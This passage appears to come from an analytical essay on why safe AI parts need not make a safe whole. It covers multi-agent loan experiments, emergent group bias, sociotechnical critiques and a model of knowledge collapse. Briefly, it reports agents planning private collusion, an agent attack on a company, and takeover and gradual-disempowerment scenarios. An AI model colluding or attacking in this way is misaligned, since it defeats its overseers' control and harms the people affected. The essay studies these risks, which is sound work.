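- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which does not contain f.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which does.

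Both agents are safe by this definition but the pair is not, and this one counterexample disproves the general guarantee. Spera says the underlying mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to get access they should not have. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods in the paper, but any reader can check the proof in a minute.

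Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI used several tools included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. The structure in the proof is therefore common in ordinary work, such as booking a trip, but this figure does not measure how often the result is forbidden.

Under the same framework, however, two safe agents remain safe when they work together if no rule requires capabilities from both. Some properties therefore carry over from the parts to the whole. For example, if a message can leave the company only when a single agent sends it, and no agent can send one, then no group of agents can either. A designer can look for restrictions of this kind.

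Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, so if one agent can reach the forbidden result alone, any group that includes it can too. In Spera's model, capabilities only accumulate and nothing can block an action. Real systems can include such a block, like the pilot who ignores a bad forecast, so the proof doesn't contradict Leveson's claim that a safe system can have unreliable parts.

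Testing every combination is rarely practical. A company with 20 agents has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups in all. Spera suggests working out the smallest dangerous combinations once, then checking each proposed group for them. Even that can take too long for a large system, and the designer has to know the rules for how capabilities combine.

### Four agents and a loan

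It follows from logic that safe parts can produce an unsafe whole, and experiments can show how much the arrangement of real models matters. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same loan applications to the same agents in different arrangements.

The researchers created 5,760 imaginary loan applications from every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents, all running on the same model, played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, each agent in turn read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided whether to approve the loan. The researchers then changed only the order of the agents.

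| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

For the larger Llama model, the gap of 21.7 percentage points means that changing the order could add up to about 1,250 approvals for the same set of applications. Approval rates tended to be lowest when the risk manager went first. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives smaller ranges for both Llama models and mentions a fourth model, Mistral 7B, which has no results in the appendix.

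The researchers also tried a parallel arrangement, in which the four agents assessed each application independently and a judge agent combined their views. This removed any effect of order, but the smallest model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. Such a system might pass a fairness test because its approval rates would be nearly equal across ethnic groups, but it would be useless to a lender and bad for borrowers who could not repay.

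Bajaj and colleagues claim that larger models make the effects of interaction stronger. Some of their evidence supports this. Agents running on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of earlier errors, while those running on the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. But order made much less difference to the large models' approval rates, and in the parallel arrangement the larger Llama model still approved fewer applicants with low credit scores (75%) than with high ones (90%). These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's position that safety depends on the arrangement and not on the scale of the model.

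The agents also had instructions to prioritize different things, so it is not very surprising that their order mattered, as it might in a committee of human lenders. A higher approval rate is not in itself a harm. The experiment shows that testing one agent, or one order, can be a poor guide to what the group will do. It does not show that any of the agents was safe to begin with, and the models were small or mid-sized and first released in 2024.

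### A group preference that no agent started with

Ashery and colleagues found something closer to pure emergence in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They had language models play a naming game, a standard way to study how groups arrive at a shared word without a leader. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, a later study of simulated debates, summarises the rules. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list, and they receive a reward if the words match and a penalty if they do not.

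After enough rounds, the whole population used the same word, although the agents had only interacted in pairs. Sometimes it was a word a single agent would have been unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, which could arise even when the agents showed no such bias in isolation.

A simplified case, not their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 agents choose between A and B, and an agent with no history picks each half the time. When two agents disagree, the one that said B switches to A 30% of the time, and the one that said A switches to B only 20% of the time. Each disagreement then slightly favours A, so a group that starts evenly divided will almost certainly reach unanimous agreement on A and stay there. An evaluator who tested each new agent alone would find no preference for either option. To detect the bias, she would have to test how agents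 respond to disagreement or observe the group.

A group of agents can prefer one arbitrary word without doing harm, but agents at many employers could do harm if they came to agree in the same way to treat a career gap as a bad sign. But hiring differs from the naming game, which rewards agreement for its own sake and has no right answer. In hiring, some candidates are better than others, and an employer that followed a bad convention would eventually lose money, though it might never realize it.

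### How far laboratory populations generalise

Großmann cites further studies with similar results. In one, groups of agents built from models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles achieved business goals better than single agents but did less well by ethical criteria. In another, agents with a shared goal sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately, although they did not always act on their plans to collude. He admits that these studies define alignment (roughly, how well a system follows human intentions or values) differently, and that none shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

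METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had acted collectively in an attack outside the laboratory, on the AI company Hugging Face. METR called this a misalignment incident, so the case does not show safe agents becoming unsafe together.

Whether the experiments generalise depends on what they are supposed to represent. If a researcher uses 100 language models to imitate 100 people, she has to show that the models behave like people. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* warns that the models' own biases may make simulated debates less realistic. If she is studying what language models do together, she does not have to show this, because the models are themselves the subject. But laboratory conditions still differ from those in which agents are deployed. Most agents in these experiments have short instructions, one simple task and no customers, and nobody steps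 in when something looks wrong. Deployed agents may also have longer memories, more tools and access to money, so an experiment could underestimate the danger as easily as exaggerate it.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for such research. An experiment should reproduce the collective behaviour, identify the process that causes it, and match evidence from systems in real use. The loan experiment meets the first standard and partly meets the second, since only the arrangement changed. Neither the loan experiment nor the naming game meets the third.

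### What follows from losing the guarantee

Großmann summarizes his argument as "alignment does not compose". Developers need to test a group of agents separately even if each agent is aligned, which means that the agents' individual alignment is not enough to justify releasing the group. Likewise, a test of the group does not show that it will be safe when it interacts with people and institutions.

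This argument shows that a group of well-tested agents is not guaranteed to be safe. It does not show that the group will probably cause harm, just as the existence of dangerous drug combinations does not show that most prescriptions are dangerous. Großmann still considers alignment an important way to reduce risk. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes safeguards on individual models as "necessary but insufficient" once models interact, although it only classifies possible risks and reports no experiments.

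Both levels matter, as a small calculation shows. Suppose four agents check contracts for dangerous clauses, and each misses one clause in ten. As with the employers' screens, the combined miss rate depends on whether their errors are independent. All four will miss only one clause in 10,000 if they are, but one in ten if the last three copy the first. Halving each agent's error rate lowers these figures to one in 160,000 and one in twenty, so better agents help in either arrangement.

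Interaction can therefore make a system either more dangerous or much safer than its parts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that designers choose most of the rules by which AI agents interact, including who speaks first, who can see which messages, and what each agent remembers. Designers can change these rules and repeat the test. Nobody has that much control over the applicants, recruiters and regulators in a labour market.

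## What science and technology studies say about users, boundaries and history

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) watch scientists and engineers at work and trace where their tools and categories come from. They argue that seemingly neutral technical choices, such as whom to test a product on, rest on assumptions about society that affect who gets hurt.

### The user in the test

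The sociologist Steve Woolgar spent 18 months in a British company that made microcomputers for schools, working as a project manager's assistant while he studied his colleagues. *Configuring the User* (1990), his account of how they tested a new machine, became something of a model for later research, according to *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology* (Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, 2019).

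The testers wanted to see how a novice would set up the computer. But the machine was secret, so they could not bring in strangers and rejected a plan to use local students. Their six subjects were two night-shift workers from the factory, a technical writer, the head of the section that ran the tests, a psychologist working temporarily at the company, and Woolgar himself.

The testers then had to judge whether each subject was behaving as a real user would. They told one to carry on as if she were doing the task normally. Another, Ruth, could not find where to plug in a printer and assumed she was being stupid, but the testers had given her a lead made for the company's earlier computers. Woolgar concluded that designers define the user through tests, manuals and warning labels, rather than simply discovering who the user is, and limit what she is likely to do. He called this configuring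 the user.

An evaluator who tests a chatbot also decides who the user is. The user might be an attacker in a refusal test and a patient in a test of medical advice. This choice affects the results. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice scored lower when the judge knew that the client was vulnerable. But an evaluator who considers only the user, however realistic, will miss people affected by systems they don't operate, such as an applicant whose letter is ranked by a screening tool, or a recruiter who has 1,000 letters to read that were written by an assistant.

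Mackay and colleagues replied to Woolgar in *Reconfiguring the user* (2000), a study of a software development method that involves users throughout. They argued that designers configure users, but that users and the designers' employers also configure designers. Hyysalo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method, because Woolgar studied what designers did and said about an imagined user, while Mackay's team also followed the technology into use. Woolgar's evidence is also thin, because it comes from one company and, as Reeves, who studies usability testing, notes, STS researchers have otherwise paid little attention to usability laboratories.

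This criticism fits AI assistants well, since developers tune them on people's ratings. But this tuning makes the problem worse for people who don't use them. The more users' ratings influence an assistant, the better it will suit those users, while someone who only receives letters it writes can't rate it.

### Where the model ends

Engineers make problems manageable by abstraction, which means leaving out details that they hope will not matter. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues described five "traps" that await people who build fair machine-learning tools this way:

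- Framing: they fail to model the whole system in which a social goal such as fairness has to hold.
- Portability: they reuse a tool in a setting for which nobody designed it, where it misleads people or does harm.
- Formalism: they treat a formula as the full meaning of a disputed idea such as fairness.
- Ripple effect: they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
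- Solutionism: they do not consider that the best solution may involve no technology.

The framing trap is the most relevant to tests of a model on its own. Suppose software that advises judges on pretrial release recommends releasing 70 out of 100 white defendants and 70 out of 100 Black defendants with similar records, so it passes a test of equal treatment. But the judges make the decisions. If they overrule 10% of the recommendations to release white defendants and 30% of those to release Black defendants, and otherwise follow the software, they release 63 white defendants and 49 Black defendants. More work on the software's fairness would not close this gap.

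A developer who finds that an assistant invents a qualification in 1% of job applications has learned something about the model but not how much harm it will do. The harm may be small if applicants reread their letters and employers check certificates, but it could be serious if a clinic hires nurses without checking.

The critics have difficulty deciding where an AI system ends. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's predictive accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define a system so broadly that it includes procurement, people's incentives and "political-economic forces", which an auditor cannot assess in six weeks. Selbst and colleagues ask designers to include the relevant people and institutions within the system's boundary, but not to give up abstraction.

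A workable rule might be to extend the boundary at least as far as whoever turns the model's output into a decision. That person is the judge for the pretrial software and the recruiter for a screening tool. For a general assistant it could be almost anyone, so the rule will help an employer more than the assistant's developer. AI ethics has often fallen into the same traps, as Silva and Oduro (2026) acknowledge in *Whose Safety?*, so calling the work "ethics" instead of "safety" would not solve the problem.

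### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A well-known case from American hospitals shows that a tool can reproduce an old inequality even when its predictions are accurate. Many hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital.

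The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care. A patient who had struggled to see a doctor therefore had low costs and got a low score.

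The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off, but 46.5% in a simulation that removed the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score.

Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers had been concerned about bias but did not realise that using cost as a stand-in for illness was hiding it. Unequal access to care had shaped the cost data before anyone trained a model on them. The same thing could happen if an employer that had promoted few women for years trained a hiring tool to predict who gets promoted.

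Obermeyer's team took the findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on national data. Together they tried a new target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019 New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, asking it either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the federal government adopted a rule requiring many healthcare providers to look for discrimination in such tools and make reasonable efforts to reduce it.

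This case largely supports the defenders of model-level work. The researchers audited a model and found that it predicted the wrong target, and a better target removed most of the bias without any reform of American healthcare. But an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers had to compare the scores with patients' health, and knowing about unequal access gave them a reason to do so.

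A better target could change who got into the programme, but it could not give anyone an earlier appointment or better insurance. Even counts of chronic illness may miss some illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The study measured who would be chosen for help but did not measure how many people became sicker without it.

### Blaming the driver

Evaluators who look for one victim and one cause also tend to decide who must prevent the harm. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which gave Kroll and colleagues their title, criticized this habit in the car industry. Industry-sponsored safety campaigns treated crashes as isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers, which made safety the responsibility of drivers, the police and road builders, but not manufacturers.

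Nader replied that responsibility was spread across society, and that manufacturers could design cars in which people survived a crash, no matter who caused it. He also gave a chapter to air pollution, which can harm people outside the car. In 1966 Congress passed a law that led to national safety standards for new cars.

American road deaths per mile have since fallen by about three-quarters, though not only because of better cars. Roads also improved, and campaigns against drink-driving targeted the individual behaviour that the industry had emphasised. Seat belts only work if manufacturers fit them and passengers wear them. Nader also got some things wrong. A federal study later found that the Chevrolet Corvair, his opening example, handled no worse than comparable cars.

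Like Woolgar's testers, engineers can define a user without asking whom they have left out. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the design researcher Ewa Luger point out that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died at higher rates as a result.

Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers repeat the car industry's mistake when they rely on benchmarks, filters and further training of the model and leave operators and users to catch the remaining problems. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" or from hypothetical future systems. That rejection does not follow from Nader's argument, because he wanted people to pay more attention to the design of the car as well as to everything around it, and a model's own behaviour is part of its design.

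### Who has to change?

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish individual-level remedies, which help people behave differently within existing rules, from system-level remedies, which change the rules. For example, a government could remind people to save for retirement or enrol everyone in a public pension. Both men had promoted individual-level remedies, but they came to think that these usually had small effects and distracted people from system-level ones. They also accused companies of encouraging the distraction, as when the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

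The journal published their article with many commentaries, some of which argued that the two kinds of remedy can support each other, because people who change their own habits may become more willing to vote for new rules. Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of "nudges" (small changes in how choices are presented), saw such attacks as a familiar argument against reform, that a modest improvement puts a larger one at risk. That may sometimes be true. In one set of experiments, reported in a paper Loewenstein co-wrote, people who could choose a green-energy nudge were less likely to support a carbon tax. But the experiments tested only one pair of policies, and governments often use both kinds of remedy at once, as they did for road safety.

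For the job-application assistant, an individual-level remedy would be to tell applicants to check every claim and use their own words. This might stop some false claims, but it would not reduce the number of letters an employer receives. To reduce that number, a recruitment site could limit how many jobs each person can apply for in a week, or employers could replace letters with a short paid task. Both would have drawbacks, such as fewer chances for someone who urgently needs work.

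Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses large technology companies of avoiding responsibility for systemic failures. It compares the focus on individual responsibility to criticism of the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. The comparison fits when a harm depends on millions of users, but it does not show that advice to AI users has weakened support for regulation.

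### Companions that remind users they are machines

AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, are a hard test for this argument because their harms often fall on the user. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) compare two narratives about human-like systems. The safety narrative attributes harm to malfunctions or users' mistakes, and its remedy is to adjust the model or display a warning. The accountability narrative attributes harm to a business that profits when people become attached, and its remedy is outside regulation.

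Maeda and Buening use the term "harm creep" for harms that grow with attachment as people use the product for its intended purpose. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) likewise traces the harm to the pattern of exchanges, not to single replies. Maeda and Buening use "safety theater" for safety measures that may reinforce the harm while passing responsibility to users. Suppose an app reminds a lonely man every hour that it is not a person, but tells him between reminders that it missed him. If he becomes dependent anyway, the company can point to the warnings and hold him responsible.

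Maeda and Buening also suggest that safety work may make matters worse, because people become attached more easily to a model with a kinder, "value-aligned" personality. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving people the same companion with and without the safety training and comparing their attachment after some months. Users' own accounts are not enough to test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that one study of Replika, a companion app, drew on Reddit posts by people who had chosen to write about their mental health. Such posts can show what kinds of harm are possible, but not how common they are or whether the app caused them.

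Not everyone who works on safety accepts the safety narrative as Maeda and Buening describe it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, had already warned that seeing an assistant as human-like was unlikely to be harmful in isolation but could lead to harm to individuals and society. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) proposes a technical response to harm creep. The system would estimate the state of its relationship with the user throughout a conversation and choose replies that keep this state within a safe range. So engineers can at least try to address gradual harm. But they would have to decide how much attachment is safe, and if they work for a company that earns more from attached users, outsiders have good reason to check the limit they choose.

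It is less clear whom an outsider should hold responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that describing AI in human terms can make developers and institutions seem less responsible for what it does. Maeda's *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance* (2025) argues that developers, designers, users and institutions together make a chatbot seem like a social being, and recommends that they share in governing it. Shared governance matches how the products work, but it could recreate the problem of many hands unless regulators give each group specific duties.

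### "Safety" as a political word

Some critics think the word "safety" itself narrows the choice of remedies. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argued this in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). US Vice President Kamala Harris had recently called for AI policy to cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity. Chen accepted that this was clever politics but feared it would reduce disputes about surveillance and workers' power to a routine of audits and reports.

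His precedent comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs, which it described as protection from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this wording helped to legitimise lawful violence. Reformers focused on modernising the police and making their procedures fairer, which left them little basis for objecting to the system of punishment itself.

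The history is a useful warning, but it cannot show that the word "safety" has the same effect everywhere. Nader also campaigned in the name of safety, and he used it to make manufacturers responsible for harms they had blamed on drivers. Dropping the word does not necessarily broaden the range of harms people consider, either. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Vallor and Luger ask, more practically, who decides which risks are high enough to matter, and to whom.

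### What 69,290 abstracts can show

Silva and Oduro tried to measure which harms researchers count. They analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used DeepSeek's language models to classify the papers by title and abstract, which labelled 2,182 as safety research and 4,226 as ethics. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

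| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 papers |

Silva and Oduro conclude that the field separates catastrophe from bias by whose harm is at stake, not by severity. The figures are striking but do not fully support this. The models processed only abstracts, so they missed any paper that reports results by race only in its main text. Part of the contrast also follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on matters such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. They did not count catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people, so a paper on stopping terrorists from building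 a biological weapon could count as mentioning no such harm.

They also placed most work on social bias in language models under ethics, which they say makes some of their findings "partly true by construction". By a rough calculation, if the 690 ethics papers on social bias and on how AI represents different groups counted as safety instead, and all of them mentioned harm to people, the share for safety would rise from 11% to 33% and the share for ethics would fall from 78% to 73%, leaving a smaller but still large gap.

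The finding that no safety paper names Black communities is much less secure, because it depends on how safety is defined. Of the 77 papers that do name them, 48 study harms of representation, such as stereotypes in generated text, and many of these would count as safety under a broader definition. To rely less on definitions, Silva and Oduro also looked at the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified. Only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe the racial harm. This shows that the two fields use different words, but not why. "Bias" and "fairness" are the usual words for such harms, and researchers may use them without having decided that the harm matters less.

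Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers accepted at these conferences while the total nearly quadrupled, so the data do not show that safety research displaced ethics. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. This suggests that safety researchers do not think only about catastrophe, although companies publish much of their work on catastrophic risk in reports that the study did not include.

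Silva and Oduro also offer a historical explanation. They cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that much of the AI safety movement descends intellectually from early twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected to an earlier version of the claim, arguing that it lumps together people with very different politics.

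Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the ancestry, it is weak evidence about what researchers believe or do today. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. A count of abstracts cannot show whether the explanation is a prejudice the field inherited or something simpler, such as a preference for problems that researchers can study with a model and a benchmark.

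Several papers in the study's collection found that two of safety researchers' own tools, filters for toxic language and training to make models better behaved, can harm speakers of African American English. A filter might flag a friendly message as abuse because of its dialect. These papers were framed and published as ethics research, and 97% of safety papers appear at conferences other than the three devoted to ethics. An engineer who follows only safety research could therefore build the next filter without hearing about the problem.

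## How effects pass between individuals, institutions and society

A filter for toxic language classifies one message at a time. But if many websites use a filter that wrongly flags African American English as abusive, some speakers may stop posting, which would change what whole websites contain. Engineers would then have fewer examples of the dialect when they train the next filter, and it would make further mistakes with individual speakers' messages.

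Environmental researchers call such effects "cross-scale". In *Scale and cross-scale dynamics*, Cash, Adger and colleagues (2006) found them pervasive and difficult to manage. *Scale Matters*, an article on water management, explains that Cash and colleagues use "scale" to mean a dimension and "level" to mean a position on it. A village, a province and a country are levels on a scale of government, and a day and a decade are levels on a scale of time. In the broad sense, a cross-scale effect passes from one level to another, whether or not it also moves between scales.

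Suppose many farmers in a dry valley each drill a well. Together they lower the water table, an upward effect from individuals to the valley. The valley council then rations water, a downward effect that also reaches farmers who never drilled. AI can have effects in both directions. Freelancers' AI-written proposals seem to have led employers to rely less on proposals. Australia responded to a flood of information requests by considering a fee that would also apply to people who write their requests without AI.

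Effects that pass from individuals to institutions or society and back can sustain a feedback loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts house prices. The predictions can influence what people pay, and those prices then influence the next predictions.

The parts of a feedback loop often run at different speeds. AI can write an applicant's letter in seconds, but an employer may take a year to change how it hires, and schools may take a decade to change how they teach writing. The benefit can appear long before the harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by the economists Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models how the speed of updating affects learning when AI pools people's beliefs and influences them in turn. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve learning across a broad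 range of conditions if it updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. In the model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one also makes people learn less about at least one subject.

Feedback loops are harder to interrupt if the body in charge works at the wrong level. In *Multilevel Governance and Cross-Scale Coordination for Natural Resource Management*, Markelova and Mwangi cite Cash and colleagues on how such a mismatch between human action and ecological systems leads to badly designed institutions. For example, a town cannot protect a river that another town pollutes upstream. A German social court that receives thousands of AI-generated claims has a similar problem, because it cannot change the AI assistant that writes them, and the developer who can may never hear about the court's backlog.

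### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of one such loop in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They asked what happens to a society's shared knowledge when AI gives everyone good advice about their own situation.

One example is a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault. She needs general knowledge of how such software works and specific knowledge of her own system, and she learns more about both as she searches. She does the work mainly to fix her own system, but if she posts her solution online, other engineers can use it.

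The model assumes that:

- specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge;
- the same effort produces both kinds;
- people consider only their own gain from this effort, because one person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to make a difference to them;
- AI gives specific advice but adds nothing to general knowledge;
- general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

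Now suppose an AI system tells the engineer what is wrong with her software. She gains less by working it out herself, so she studies less, and at first she is better off. But other engineers do the same, and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. The next group of engineers inherits less general knowledge, so they can do less with specific advice, however accurate it is. They also study less, because their own discoveries are harder to use, and the stock shrinks again.

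In the model, X measures how precisely people know the general facts. In each period their effort adds k to this stock, and then the world changes by an amount d, which makes part of it obsolete:

X in the next period = 1 / (1/(X + k) + d)

Suppose d is 0.05 and the stock is 4. If people contribute 1 each period, the stock rises to 5 and change brings it back to 4, so it is stable. If AI advice leads them to contribute only 0.5, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 2.9 if contributions stayed there. But a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, so contributions fall below 0.5, and the stock either settles below 2.9 or disappears.

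Which of these happens depends partly on the elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly people respond when extra effort becomes less rewarding. A 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about a third if it is 4.

The critical elasticity in the model is 4. Suppose people make just enough effort to maintain a very small stock of knowledge, and the stock then halves. Maintaining it now takes only a quarter of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than they need, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

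If the elasticity is below 4, a society that starts with any general knowledge ends up at the same stable level and cannot get trapped at a lower one. More accurate AI reduces that stable level, and extremely accurate AI brings it close to zero.

If the elasticity is above 4, there is a tipping point in a society's level of knowledge. A society that starts above it keeps a high level of knowledge, while one that starts below it eventually loses all its knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, a society can no longer sustain the high level, and its knowledge collapses from any starting point.

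Each generation in the model chooses the effort that is best for itself, given the knowledge it inherits. A study of users in the first period would correctly find that AI had helped them. In the long run, moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. For a society with an elasticity above 4 that shares knowledge very widely, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the way to the level that causes collapse, so a regulator who could not measure either level exactly would have little room for error.

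The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises its remedy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. But in the model, a society that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the moratorium. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that no company has an incentive to make its own product worse. They prefer the model's other remedy, helping people share what they learn, which always raises welfare in the basic model.

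### When knowledge does not collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical and did not estimate the elasticity of effort, which may well be below 4 in some professions. Medical schools, for example, require years of training, so doctors cannot stop learning just because a machine gives good advice.

Wider sharing also increases the accuracy that a society can tolerate before knowledge collapses. But when the group that pools its knowledge is already very large, doubling the tolerable accuracy requires roughly squaring the number of people in the group.

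AI might also help people pool their knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if this help grows slowly enough as AI becomes more accurate, general knowledge still vanishes, but their proof does not cover faster growth. They also consider AI that produces general knowledge itself, which they think is most realistic in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal mathematics. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level.

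Kallel and El Louadi think the weakest part of the model is its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has already produced results that any biologist can use. An assistant could also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that more people learn from the same work. If such contributions grow quickly enough as AI improves, more accurate AI could increase general knowledge.

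Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. Real societies include older people who learned before AI arrived and can teach the young, and people who enjoy learning for its own sake. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability. This is plausible, though older people might only delay a collapse if nobody replaced their knowledge when they died.

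### What happened on Stack Overflow

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where ChatGPT was restricted.

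Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the website for longer. Three years after the release, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend. Languages with the most existing questions tended to lose the most. The researchers also had a language model classify 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

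The share of advanced questions can rise even as their number falls. If Python questions also fell to 80% below trend, advanced questions would be roughly 28% below it and basic ones about 96% below. The classification of questions is also less reliable than the count. Four people rated 324 questions to provide a standard for the language model, but the researchers used only the 124 on which all four agreed. A separate measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, rose by only 4.9% relative to its trend across 13 programming languages.

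The decline is consistent with the model, in which AI reduces public contributions, but the loss of knowledge may be smaller than the decline suggests. Another repeated question about how to write a simple loop adds little to what programmers already know. Some discussion may also have moved elsewhere. *Good Question!* (2026) cites research that found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, where people have stronger social ties. Programmers may also be recording solutions in company documents that outsiders cannot see.

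None of these findings shows that programmers now know less or that later programmers are worse off, and none estimates the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that researchers have found evidence for separate links but have not observed the whole loop.

Kallel and El Louadi propose watching whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, which they call the most distinctive prediction of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. This would be a useful test of the broader theory, but in the model's equations the accuracy of specific advice stays fixed, and people suffer because they lack the general knowledge to use it. A better test of the original model would check whether people with equally accurate advice make worse decisions as general knowledge declines.

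### From gradual harm to catastrophe

A loss of shared knowledge could be serious without threatening humanity's survival, but some researchers argue that slow effects could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Each of these lesser harms may be serious on its own, unlike the individual contributions to Feinberg's accumulative harm.

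*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that does not require a shock. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. People may also lose the means to object, because whoever controls the economy can influence the law, and the law in turn shapes the economy. Humans might eventually be unable to regain control, even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

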